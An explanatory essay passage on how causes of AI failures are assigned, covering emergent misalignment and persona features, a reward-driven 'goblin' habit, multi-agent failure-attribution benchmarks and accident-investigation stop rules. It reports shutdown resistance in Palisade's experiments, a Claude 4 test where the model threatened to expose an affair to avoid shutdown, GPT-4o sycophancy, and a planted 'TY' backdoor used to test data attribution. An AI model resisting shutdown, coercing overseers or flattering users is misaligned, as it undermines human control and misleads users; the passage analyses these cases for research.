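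Which feature to name as the cause is also less clear than it first seemed. OpenAI later studied the features that became less active after fine-tuning on bad advice. The one whose activity fell most is normally active at the start of every chatbot answer, so the company called it the "assistant persona" feature. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. The misalignment could therefore be attributed either to too much activity in the villain features or to too little in the assistant features. OpenAI describes the villain features as drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protection against it, because steering with many of the assistant features worked in only one direction. When OpenAI ranked features by attribution instead of by change in activity, the "provocative" feature came first.

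The pretraining explanation requires that the personas existed before anyone fine-tuned the model on bad examples. Researchers studying emergent misalignment had usually found them by examining models that were already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead extracts persona directions from the model before fine-tuning and tests them against random directions. It describes this as the difference between "a pre-existing cause and a post-hoc descriptor".

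Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found another sign that the original model matters. Misaligned models behave much worse on some questions than on others, and the original model's activations on a question helped to predict the fine-tuned model's score on it. So fine-tuning seems to determine whether a model becomes misaligned, but the questions it misbehaves on seem to depend partly on the original model.

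But the good and bad copies had the same pretraining, so by Hesslow's standard, pretraining can't explain the difference between them. It could count as the cause only if we compared GPT-4o with a model that had never read about villains.

### Tracing an answer to its training examples

Researchers have a general method for such questions, called training data attribution. It ranks the examples a model learned from by how much each one influenced a particular output. Ideally, we would measure this influence by training the model again without the example:

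influence = error rate with the full training set − error rate without this example.

This is the "but for" test applied to training data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody uses it on large models because each removal requires another training run, and that Shapley values need repeated retraining too. The test can also miss redundant causes, as it did with the two misprinted leaflets. If 100 documents contain the same false claim, each could score zero.

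Influence functions, a common substitute, use gradients to estimate what retraining would do. They are slow for large models and often inaccurate. Li and colleagues propose a cheaper comparison between each training example and the faulty answer:

1. Run the model on a training example and record the activations at the last token of the prompt, which should summarise what the model has read.
2. Calculate the gradient at the first token of the response, which shows how the activations would have to change to make that response more likely.
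3. Join the two sets of numbers into a "signature" for the example.
4. Make a signature for the faulty answer in the same way, and rank the training examples by how closely theirs match it.

The researchers measure the match by the cosine similarity of the two signatures. They can also compare gradients token by token to find the words in an example that best match the faulty answer.

They tested the method by planting bad examples and trying to find them. In one test, they fine-tuned three models on 900 ordinary examples and 100 that contained a factual error, for instance that the chemical symbol for silver is Na (it is Ag). The models repeated this error in 80% to 87% of test questions. For an average wrong answer, 94 to 98 of the 100 top-ranked examples were planted. The token scores picked out "Na".

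In another test, 250 of 5,000 training examples taught the model to change the sentiment of its answer whenever a prompt began with "TY". These planted examples made up at least 99.9% of the newer method's top 100, but under 10% of each older method's, little better than the 5% expected from a random ranking.

Models fine-tuned only on clean data never output Na for silver, which shows that the 100 planted examples, as a group, caused the errors. The ranking then found members of that group by their resemblance to the answer. These are impressive results for a search tool, but a document could resemble a faulty answer without having influenced it, so the ranking alone doesn't show causation. A stronger test would remove the top-ranked examples, retrain, and check whether the error went away.

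Planted errors are also easier to trace than many real faults. If the pharmacy's model had learned the 50 mg figure from a document in its training data, this method might find that document. But the model's tendency to copy numbers could come from thousands of examples in which copying was correct, so none of them would look like a mistake.

### The text behind the villains

Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, which makes the villain hypothesis even harder to test. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used a million documents from a public collection of web pages as a stand-in. They first confirmed that persona features could control the four open models they studied. Steering one model with a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while fine-tuning on bad advice produced them at most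 35% of the time.

They then ranked the documents by how strongly each activated the features that caused misalignment. Fan pages about villains, accounts of abuse and coercive control, and sarcastic blog posts about politics ranked near the top. If the models had learned their bad personas from such documents, fine-tuning on more documents like these might make the models adopt those personas.

In one experiment, fine-tuning on human-written documents mostly didn't make models misaligned. The researchers turned the documents into answers to suitable questions, cleaned up the formatting and fine-tuned three models on them. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini used the same documents as inspiration for new questions and answers, the rate rose to 10.4%, with less than 10% incoherence. The new answers may have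 raised the rate because they were in a chatbot's usual format or because a model had written them, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Vetter and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write questions and answers inspired by random documents. For the larger of the two Gemma models they compared, misalignment was 4.0% with random documents and 10.4% with the selected ones. They conclude that the content contributes the larger share of the effect, which is true for this model but not for the smaller one, where the rates were 3.75% and 6.25%. The effect probably can't be divided into shares, because the selected content did little in its human-written form and the model-written form did less with random content. The content and the model-written form each seem to need the other to have their full effect.

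As Vetter and colleagues acknowledge, none of this shows that the documents taught any model its personas. The feature activations are only correlational evidence, and fine-tuning a finished model on stories about villains is different from never having shown it any. A direct test would add or remove such documents during pretraining, which they couldn't afford to do. The pretraining text is therefore the most distant of the three candidates and the one with the weakest evidence, though the hypothesis about it is plausible.

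### Where the goblins came from

Researchers created emergent misalignment on purpose, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless habit that developed by accident. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models used more and more metaphors about goblins, gremlins and similar creatures.

In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1 launched, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

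The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that the goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". A Nerdy answer therefore had about 78 times as many mentions, on average, as any other answer:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

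The system prompt for this personality called for "playful use of language" and described the world as strange, but the published portion doesn't mention any creatures. So the investigators examined the reinforcement learning. For each task, they compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

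The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. During training, mentions had risen by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. A fivefold rise, for example, might take mentions from 100 to 500 per ten thousand answers with the prompt, and from 1 to 5 per ten thousand without it. The habit can therefore spread to answers without the prompt and still be much more common in answers with it.

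OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Once the model had learned to mention goblins, some of its outputs were used for later fine-tuning, which made such mentions even more likely. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. A search for other overused creatures found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### Four candidates for one habit

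OpenAI treats the reward as the root cause. The evidence is consistent with this, but it comes from comparing outputs that already existed. The company doesn't report training a model without the reward to see whether it still mentioned goblins. Answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. A simple test would be to replace "goblin" with a duller word in thousands of answers and score them again.

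The evidence about the personality prompt is better because OpenAI removed it. When the company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. The weights hadn't changed, so the prompt clearly mattered for that model. But GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. If OpenAI had stopped at the prompt, it would have found a cause that passed the "but for" test for most of GPT-5.4's goblin mentions, but removing that cause would not have fixed the next model.

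The reuse of outputs could explain why the habit persisted, because it could carry goblins from one model into another, which the prompt could not. But we can't tell from the goblins in the data how many of GPT-5.5's goblins came from there and how many came from the reward. Later models may not settle this either. The company both removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data, so either change could be responsible if the goblins disappear. Four small training runs, one for each combination of keeping or removing the reward and applying or omitting the filter, would separate the two effects.

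The last possible cause is the decision not to look further in November. GPT-5.5 started training before anyone had found the source of the goblins, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool. If the company had traced the habit in November, it could have changed the reward and the data in time. We don't know that an earlier investigation would have succeeded, since the pattern was fainter then. But the delay is still a reasonable answer to why GPT-5.5 had goblins when OpenAI could have prevented them. An audit of rewards wouldn't reveal this cause, and companies that investigate their own models might be slow to acknowledge it.

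None of these candidates explains where the first goblins came from. A reward can only favour words that the model already uses sometimes, so something in the earlier training must have led it to use goblins as a metaphor.

### Why did models resist being shut down?

The goblins were known, and the question was how they had got into the models. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, reported that some models sabotaged attempts to switch them off. In 2025, people disagreed about whether this behaviour came from the models or from what the testers had told them.

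*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

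Rajamanoharan and Nanda, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thought that the models resisted shutdown because the instructions were ambiguous, rather than because they wanted to survive. The user had asked the model to solve the problems, and shutting down would prevent that, so the model had to guess which request mattered more. When they told three models that the shutdown took priority, and how to comply with it, the resistance disappeared. It didn't return when they said that the model would be wiped and replaced by a better one, though that should have made a desire to survive strongest. The models also complied when the shutdown came after they had finished their task.

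Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to have found a survival drive. They agreed that the models were mostly trying to complete the task, but saw that as a problem in itself. They think current training methods produce models that "go hard" at tasks and are therefore harder to interrupt. They also pointed out that clearer instructions had not stopped every model, and that with enough searching, people can find instructions that suppress almost any particular behaviour.

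Both sides reject a strong survival drive, and their two remaining explanations are compatible. Resistance requires both ambiguous instructions and a model with a strong tendency to finish its task. Schlatter and colleagues' figures support both explanations. The same plain instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4, so the difference must lie in the models. Instructions also matter, because telling Grok 4 that allowing the shutdown took priority over literally everything else reduced its resistance from 72% to 2%.

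The absence of resistance after clear instructions is good evidence against a strong desire to survive, since we'd expect a model with that desire to resist at least some of the time. But the experiments can't rule out a weak preference for survival, because a model that sets this preference aside when instructions are clear would behave exactly like a model without it.

Thorstad doubts that the study supports broad conclusions. The study covers one task in which no significant harm could occur, and most of the resistance that remained after models were told to comply came from a single model. Thorstad also describes a test by other researchers, in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Ambiguous instructions about mathematics problems can't explain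 that threat, and stating which of two requests takes priority may not prevent such behaviour.

The cause a developer chooses therefore determines how many cases the fix covers. Clearer instructions take almost no effort to add and work well in this test, but each new conflict between a task and a human's wishes may need its own instruction. Training models to be less single-minded could cover many such conflicts at once, but it would take far more work and might make the models worse at long tasks.

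### Stability, specificity and proportionality

Can we say anything more general about which of these causes is the better one to name? Woodward has suggested three ways in which causal relationships differ, originally to make sense of explanations in biology:

- **Stability** is the extent to which a relationship still holds when background conditions change. The link between a model's resistance and one form of words isn't very stable if it depends on which model reads them.
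- **Specificity** is the degree of control that the cause gives over the effect. A radio's tuning dial is specific, because each position gives a different station, while the on/off switch only determines whether we hear anything. Woodward also calls a cause specific if it has few other effects.
- **Proportionality** means describing the cause with the right amount of detail. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet card. "The card was red" is a better explanation than "the card was scarlet", because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson one too.

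In *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, Calcott (2017) explores Woodward's idea that specificity explains why biologists treat some causes as mere triggers. For example, a single protein can start the formation of an entire body part. Biologists say it permits the process rather than instructs it, because it works like a simple switch.

These criteria let us assess a cause by more than how unusual it is or who could have prevented it. They favour the reward on the evidence from the goblin investigation, though less strongly than the phrase "root cause" suggests.

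The link between the reward and the goblins seems fairly stable, because mentions rose both with and without the Nerdy prompt, though we don't know whether the same reward would have had this effect on a different model. The link is probably also specific, meaning that a reward for metaphors about teapots would have produced teapots. Whether the cause is proportional to the effect depends on how we describe the cause. "The Nerdy reward" is too broad, since the company could have rewarded a nerdy style without rewarding goblins. "A reward for the word 'goblin'" is too narrow, because metaphors with gremlins also scored well. OpenAI's description, high rewards for metaphors with creatures, is about right.

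The personality prompt is a weaker candidate for the cause. Removing it reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5 mentioned them often without it, so the link isn't stable across models. The prompt also isn't specific, since it affected the mentions more like a switch than a dial and changed the tone of the whole answer. Much of its wording, such as the passage on the scientific method, was probably irrelevant to goblins. Describing the cause as "a context that called for playful, nerdy language" would be more proportional, and it would also cover Codex, which OpenAI describes as "quite nerdy" even without the prompt.

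Reusing outputs as training data passes on whatever habits the outputs contain, so the practice is not specific to goblins. The contents of those outputs are much more specific. If they had been full of badgers, the next model's outputs would presumably have been too. So "GPT-5.5 trained on outputs full of creature words" is a better causal claim than "GPT-5.5 trained on model outputs". For GPT-5.5 it may be as good an explanation as the reward, and only the missing training runs could show which mattered more.

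The November decision does badly on nearly every count. Its effect depended on whether an investigation would have found the reward, whether the company would have acted on the finding, and when the company began training the next model. The decision also wasn't specific to goblins, since it would have let any other verbal tic through.

But a cause with many bad effects can be an especially good one to change, as Woodward accepts, giving smoking as an example. Removing the reward for creature metaphors prevents creature metaphors. A rule requiring somebody to find the source of any word whose use more than doubles after a launch would also apply to the next odd habit, whatever reward or training data caused it. The rule would have caught "goblin" in November, though not "gremlin", whose use rose 52%.

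## Do experts agree on which step made an AI agent fail?

We can't settle how the goblins got into GPT-5.5 without training runs that OpenAI hasn't reported. Failures by AI agents are a fairer test of whether people can agree on a cause, because a log records most of what happened. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, such as searching the web, running code or sending instructions to other agents. Failure attribution means naming the agent and the step responsible when such a system fails. If two experts read the same log and name different steps, hidden internals alone can't explain their disagreement.

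Some logs leave out a lot, though. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 annotated failures by teams of agents. Its logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it was given to read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the cases. That paper's own benchmark has 220 failures and includes each agent's inputs and settings. GPT-4o named the right step 28% of the time with these full logs, compared with 16% with only the outputs.

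### The earliest fix and the point of no return

Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that an agent made at step t, replace it with a correct action, keep the earlier steps as they were and let the later ones follow from the correction. If τ′ is the resulting run, the mistake is decisive when

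Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

This applies the "but for" test to a single step. If several mistakes in one run pass the test, the researchers count the earliest as the cause.

Chen and colleagues ask when failure became inevitable. If τ≤t is the run up to and including step t, the cause is the smallest t for which

Z(τ≤t followed by c) = 1 for every feasible continuation c,

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

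We can call these the earliest fix and the point of no return. To see how they differ, suppose the pharmacy replaces its chatbot with a team of agents. A customer asks how many 2.5 mg tablets make up the maximum daily dose. This time the leaflet correctly says 5 mg, so the answer is two.

| Step | Agent | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the Searcher for the maximum dose and tells the Checker to compare it with the leaflet |
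| 2 | Searcher | Opens the leaflet for a different drug and closes it again |
| 3 | Searcher | Opens the right leaflet but reports 50 mg |
| 4 | Calculator | Divides 50 by 2.5 and gets 20 tablets |
| 5 | Planner | Passes both figures to the Checker |
| 6 | Checker | Approves them without opening the leaflet |
| 7 | Writer | Puts the approved figures into a message, which it has no power to alter |
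| 8 | Writer | Sends the message |

The earliest fix that would have prevented the failure is at step 3. Correcting step 2 wouldn't have helped, because the Searcher would still have misread the right leaflet. If the Searcher had reported 5 mg at step 3, the Calculator would have got two tablets and the Checker would have approved a correct answer. The point of no return is step 6. Until then the Checker could have caught the error, and afterwards no agent could change the figures. So the Searcher is responsible if we go by the earliest fix, and the Checker is responsible if we go by the point of no return, even though nobody disputes anything in the log.

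The failure needed both the misreading at step 3 and the missed check at step 6, and the definitions are two ways of choosing which step to blame. The choice affects the repair, because a developer who blames step 3 will work on how the Searcher reads leaflets, while one who blames step 6 will work on the Checker, which could then catch the Calculator's mistakes too. The definitions give the same answer when a mistake can't be undone once an agent makes it, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

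Both definitions are also vague about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later steps are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this means that every later agent then acts correctly, correcting any mistake would make the run succeed, and opening the wrong leaflet at step 2 would become the cause. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the system itself continue from the corrected step, so it can make the same later mistakes again.

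The point of no return depends on which continuations are "feasible". Since reruns can come out differently, there is nearly always some small chance that a later agent will notice an error. Chen and colleagues deal with this by considering each agent's role. In their example, one agent invents a fact and a verifier that should have caught it doesn't, so they blame the verifier. If our Planner had asked the Checker to look only for spelling mistakes, the blame would presumably move back to the Searcher, even if the Checker had done the same thing. As with Jack and the houseplant, the cause depends partly on who was supposed to do what.

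*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses another definition, the "origin" of a failure: the earliest step at which the state of the task went wrong in a way that led to the failure. It compares these origins with the human labels on 88 Who&When runs, but doesn't require an exact match because "they answer different questions". It counts an origin as a real disagreement only if it comes after the labelled step, since an earlier origin is consistent with both definitions.

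### Failures with no point of no return

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, checked how often a failure has a point of no return. They used agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers by changing records in a database. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state, so software can determine whether the right actions after a given step could still have rescued the run.

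In one set of 596 failures, only 66 (11.1%) contained a step that made success impossible. In the others, the agent stopped too early or handed the customer over to a human while the task was still achievable. In these cases, Naagarajan and Streif label the step where the agent gave up, but they say this is a convention.

The share depends heavily on the task. For the same agent, it was 36.4% with airline customers and 2.3% with retail customers. For a different agent on a telecoms benchmark, it was 87.4%. Even if a benchmark labels a decisive step in every failure, most of those failures may therefore not have one.

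The convention also makes the labels easy to guess. On three of these test sets, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. An AI judge that read the runs did worse, partly because nobody had told it the convention. When the researchers explained that the decisive step of an unfinished task is the point where the agent gives up, the judge's accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another.

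### How closely do experts agree?

Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling Who&When. Each first labelled a third of the logs and marked the labels they were unsure about, which made up 15% to 30% depending on the expert. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, and checked one another's work. The published labels therefore look unanimous, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that when several agents made mistakes, the experts had to pick the most severe one, and that severity can be subjective. The most severe mistake needn't be the earliest decisive one, so the experts may not always have applied the formal definition.

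Chen and colleagues measured agreement before any discussion, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 if the labels always match and 0 if they match no more often than they would by chance. Their annotators' alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. If labels assigned by chance would name different steps 90% of the time (an invented figure), an alpha of 0.64 would mean that the annotators named different steps in 0.36 × 90%, or about 32%, of comparisons.

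That is fairly good agreement for long logs, but the annotators still disagreed on many cases, even with complete logs and a shared definition. It's also unclear how many logs the figures are based on. According to the paper, the researchers divided the logs among the three annotators in this round, but alpha can only be calculated from logs that at least two people labeled.

In, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, kept the disagreements instead of resolving them. They collected 289 logs for a benchmark called MP-Bench and hired three experts with between five and more than ten years' experience in AI. Each expert read all the logs independently. For every step, they recorded whether it was a failure, and if so, why and what the agent should have done. These are the results for the steps that at least one expert marked:

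| Experts who marked the step | Share of marked steps |
|---|---|
| All three | 16.2% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| One | 56.1% |

More than half of the marked steps were therefore marked by only one expert. From these shares we can calculate that when one expert had marked a step, another expert chosen at random had also marked it about 48% of the time. Unlike alpha, this figure isn't adjusted for chance agreement. It would have been 50% if each expert had marked half of all the steps at random.

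### Different ideas of the right strategy

According to In and colleagues, the experts disagree because they assume different correct strategies. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and counts it as a mistake when they start by writing code. Another analyst considers that a reasonable way to start. Both contrast the log with a run that would have succeeded, but they have different runs in mind.

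This diagnosis probably explains some of the disagreement. In the pharmacy's log, an expert who thinks doses should always come from an official register would object to opening any leaflet, while one who trusts leaflets would object only to the misreading.

But the experts' instructions suggest another explanation. Under the written guide, they had to mark every incorrect action, including repeats of the same error, but did not have to identify the one that decided the outcome. One expert may have been stricter than the others. If one marks every wasted click and the other two mark only serious errors, many steps will have a mark from only one expert, even if all three agree about the best strategy. An incorrect action can also be harmless, like our Searcher's visit to the wrong leaflet. MP-Bench is therefore better evidence of disagreement about what counts as a mistake than of disagreement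 about what caused the failure.

Three experts are also too few to show whether a step that only one of them marked reflects a reasonable minority view or a mistake. A larger panel would help, and so would comparing the experts' descriptions of what the agent should have done. If the diagnosis is right, experts who marked different steps should often have described different plans.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, found other sources of ambiguity when they reviewed 29 of the Who&When logs. They considered 14 of the labels uncertain, some for more than one reason. In nine cases, the agents had tried several plans in turn, each with its own mistake. In five, the problem arose in the interaction between two agents. For example, one agent told another to click on a control that didn't exist, and the second clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting that the control was missing.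 In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step.

### Do benchmarks with one answer understate the models?

The best scores in the original Who&When tests were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. In and colleagues attribute such low scores to the benchmark accepting only one answer, rather than to the models lacking ability. They asked each model about each MP-Bench log three times, ranked the steps by how often the model named them, and compared that ranking with one based on how many experts had marked each step. Their score is 1 for a perfect ranking and gives more credit for placing widely marked steps near the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long logs and 0.79 on short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings.

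We can't compare these scores with step accuracy. Suppose that three experts marked step 3, two marked step 6 and one marked step 4, and that a model ranks them 6, 3, 4. With the usual discount for lower places, and credit in proportion to the number of experts, the model scores

(2/1 + 3/1.585 + 1/2) / (3/1 + 2/1.585 + 1/2) ≈ 0.92.

If a benchmark accepted only step 3, the same model would score 0, because its first choice was step 6. The MP-Bench models were also newer than those in the original Who&When tests, and In and colleagues don't report step accuracy on the same logs. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of the scoring from that of better models.

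The review by Ma and colleagues is a more direct test. GPT-5 named the labelled step in 53% of the 15 logs whose labels they considered certain, compared with 7% of the 14 uncertain ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44% and 24%. We would expect this pattern if doubtful labels make models look worse. But the samples are small, and the reviewers considered how certain the labels were after comparing them with models' answers, which may have made them more likely to doubt labels the models had missed. Even on the certain cases, GPT-5 was wrong about half the time.

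Scores on Who&When have also risen a great deal. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic to name the agent and step at fault. The best step accuracy was 52.4% on short logs and 39.3% on long ones, and the best agent accuracy was 82.1%, on long logs. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, had a model map how each step used earlier ones before choosing a step. With GLM-5.2, this raised step accuracy from 17.9% to 52.7% and agent accuracy from 62.5% to 72.3%. The labels hadn't changed, so much of the weakness in 2025 must have come from the models and how researchers used them.

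Models do better still when the cause is known. Who&When Pro, a successor benchmark, took successful runs, inserted an error into each and kept those that then failed. Each failure can therefore be compared with the same run without the error, which succeeded. Deng and colleagues' method identified an accepted step in 80.3% of 300 such logs, using the same model that scored 52.7% on the original benchmark. Part of the gap comes from easier conditions, since some of the new logs have several accepted answers. In tests by Jin and colleagues, random guessing was also right more often on the new benchmark (26%) than on the original's short logs (16%) or long logs (6%).

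All this supports a weaker version of the claim. Benchmarks with a single answer understate what models can do, but in 2025 the models were also much worse at the task.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations contain information about the failed step that is missing from its answers. They trained simple classifiers to find the step that annotators had labelled as the mistake from a model's activations. For one small model, the classifier found the labelled step in 47.6% of short logs, while the model itself, asked in three different ways, found it in at most 14.3%. But the classifier was trained on other Who&When labels, so it may have learned the annotators' habits, such as how far into a run they tend to place the mistake. It could then predict the labels better than the model does even if the activations contain no information about what caused the failure.

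### When a vote becomes the root cause

New datasets still mostly give each failure one label. To train their system, Jin and colleagues collected 1,496 failed runs and asked three AI judges, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, to name the root-cause step in each:

| How the judges voted | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 766 | 51% |
| Two of three agreed | 346 | 23% |
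| Sent to manual review | 384 | 26% |

"Unanimous" here means all the judges who returned a usable answer agreed. The dataset lists one root cause for every failure, whether the judges were unanimous, split or overruled by a person. Jin and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest step whose correction makes the run succeed, but they don't describe any reruns to check that the chosen steps meet this definition.

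The vote doesn't record why the judges disagreed. If two judges name step 3 of the pharmacy's log and one names step 6, the third judge may have misread the log or may have been looking for the point of no return. In the second case, all three judges understood the failure, and the majority only shows which definition was more popular. Adding more judges wouldn't fix this. A unanimous vote wouldn't either, because three models that all prefer early mistakes would agree on step 3.

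The vote also leaves a relevant cause labeled as an ordinary step. Correcting either step 3 or step 6 would have saved the customer, but a developer who sees only the label has no reason to look at the Checker. A system that learns from these labels has the same problem. Jin and colleagues train theirs to represent the root-cause step differently from all the others in the log, and especially from the earlier step that the system rates most suspicious. This makes sense if the earlier step is a false lead. But if it is the step that the outvoted judge named, the system learns to dismiss a possible cause because only one of the three judges chose it.

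MP-Bench's ranking is an improvement because it keeps the steps that fewer experts marked. But MP-Bench recommends fixing the steps with the most marks first, and the number of marks shows how easily people notice a mistake, not how much it affected the answer. All three experts might mark an obvious but harmless slip, while only one notices the unit error that made the answer wrong.

### Running the log again

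Rerunning the agents from a corrected step tests whether the correction changes the outcome, whatever the experts think. *VERSE* (2026) concludes from its own reruns that this test is necessary, because reading a log reveals the kind of failure far more reliably than the step that caused it.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a careful way to test a suspected step. The software restores the run to the moment before that step, substitutes a different action and lets the same agent continue, several times. As a control, it also repeats the original action and continues from there, because the agent may succeed on a second attempt anyway. If the pharmacy's agents got the dose right in 8 of 10 reruns with a corrected step 3 and in 3 of 10 with the original (invented numbers), the correction would account for about five of the eight successes.

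Ma and colleagues tried this on a larger scale with a model that read logs of failed runs, guessed what had gone wrong and rewrote an instruction or plan. They ran each change three times and considered the guess validated if at least two runs succeeded. In one set of 63 guesses about easier tasks, they validated 22, partly validated 8 and refuted 15, while 18 were inconclusive, generally because the agents hadn't carried out the new instruction. In one refuted case, the model guessed that an agent had failed to find a file, but the agent had already opened it.

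Reruns don't always narrow the candidates to a single step, either. Ma and colleagues found that different changes could each repair the same failed task, as we would expect when it took several mistakes to cause the failure. Two experts could therefore name different steps, and fixing either one could make the task succeed.

Some failures came from the agents' tools rather than from a step. In one inconclusive case, the agents had to find a link at the bottom of a web page, and the model told the browsing agent to go straight there. The browsing agent had no tool for jumping to the end of a page, so it scrolled down once and missed the link. After the researchers added the tool and improved how the agent read PDF files, the rewritten instructions solved this case and two others that had been inconclusive. An expert who could answer only with an agent and a step number would have had to blame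 the browsing agent, or whichever agent sent it to the page, for a tool that the developers had left out.

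## Who decides which cause goes on the record?

The researchers designed the labels so that the people labelling the agents' logs could name only an agent and a step. After a real incident, somebody also has to decide how far back to look, which causes to name and how much to publish. For most AI failures, the company that built the model makes these decisions, because it holds the weights, the logs and the training data.

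### Where the search stops

Every cause has earlier causes, so investigators need a stop rule, a stated or unstated criterion for when to stop looking for them. In 1990, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen wrote that investigators tend to stop when they run out of information, or when they find something abnormal but familiar that seems a reasonable explanation and that they know how to fix.

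By this rule, the pharmacy's investigators would stop at the misprint, because misprints are unusual but familiar, and correcting a leaflet takes minutes. The chain of events goes back further, since something led the printing works to miss the error. The preference for causes with known cures resembles Collingwood's view that the cause of an event, for a given person, is whatever that person can control. The rule also means that investigators will seldom find a new kind of cause, because nobody recognises it or knows how to cure it. This is a serious drawback when investigating language models, which keep failing in new ways.

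Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators about what keeps them from the ideal of fixing whatever they find. *What you find is not always what you fix*, Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study, reports a wide range of influences, most of which looked more like the pressures behind organisational accidents than like faulty reasoning. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", causes for which somebody could find a remedy that was practical at the time. Hospital teams did much the same when they settled on a cause of mutual convenience. Interviews with 22 people can show that these pressures exist, but not how often they change the result.

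One of the pressures is a lack of staff. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices* surveyed 108 Swedish investigators in healthcare, transport, nuclear power and rescue services, who thought investigations were understaffed. The investigators also differed in how far they saw the "human factor" as a dominant cause of accidents, so some would presumably have traced the same accident to different causes.

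Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, call the choice of stop rule arbitrary. They think it depends largely on investigators' assumptions about how accidents happen, which come from experience and from the investigation method and often go unstated. "Arbitrary" seems too strong for an investigator who stops where repairs become impractical, since that is a reason to stop. But what is practical depends on who is investigating. For example, a pharmacy that rents its chatbot can't retrain the model, but the developer can.

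Developers and outsiders are therefore likely to stop tracing a failure's causes early for different reasons. Outsiders who have only the chatbot's answers run out of information before they can trace the failure to training. Developers have the information, but may stop before reaching a cause that would be expensive to fix or embarrassing to publish. Readers of the report can't easily tell why the investigation stopped.

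### Two explanations in one week

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave the first explanation, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A few days later, on 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a much longer one. The update had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward based on whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The company believed that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward,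 which had been limiting sycophancy.

In its second account, OpenAI also described how the update passed the company's checks. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. No test before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

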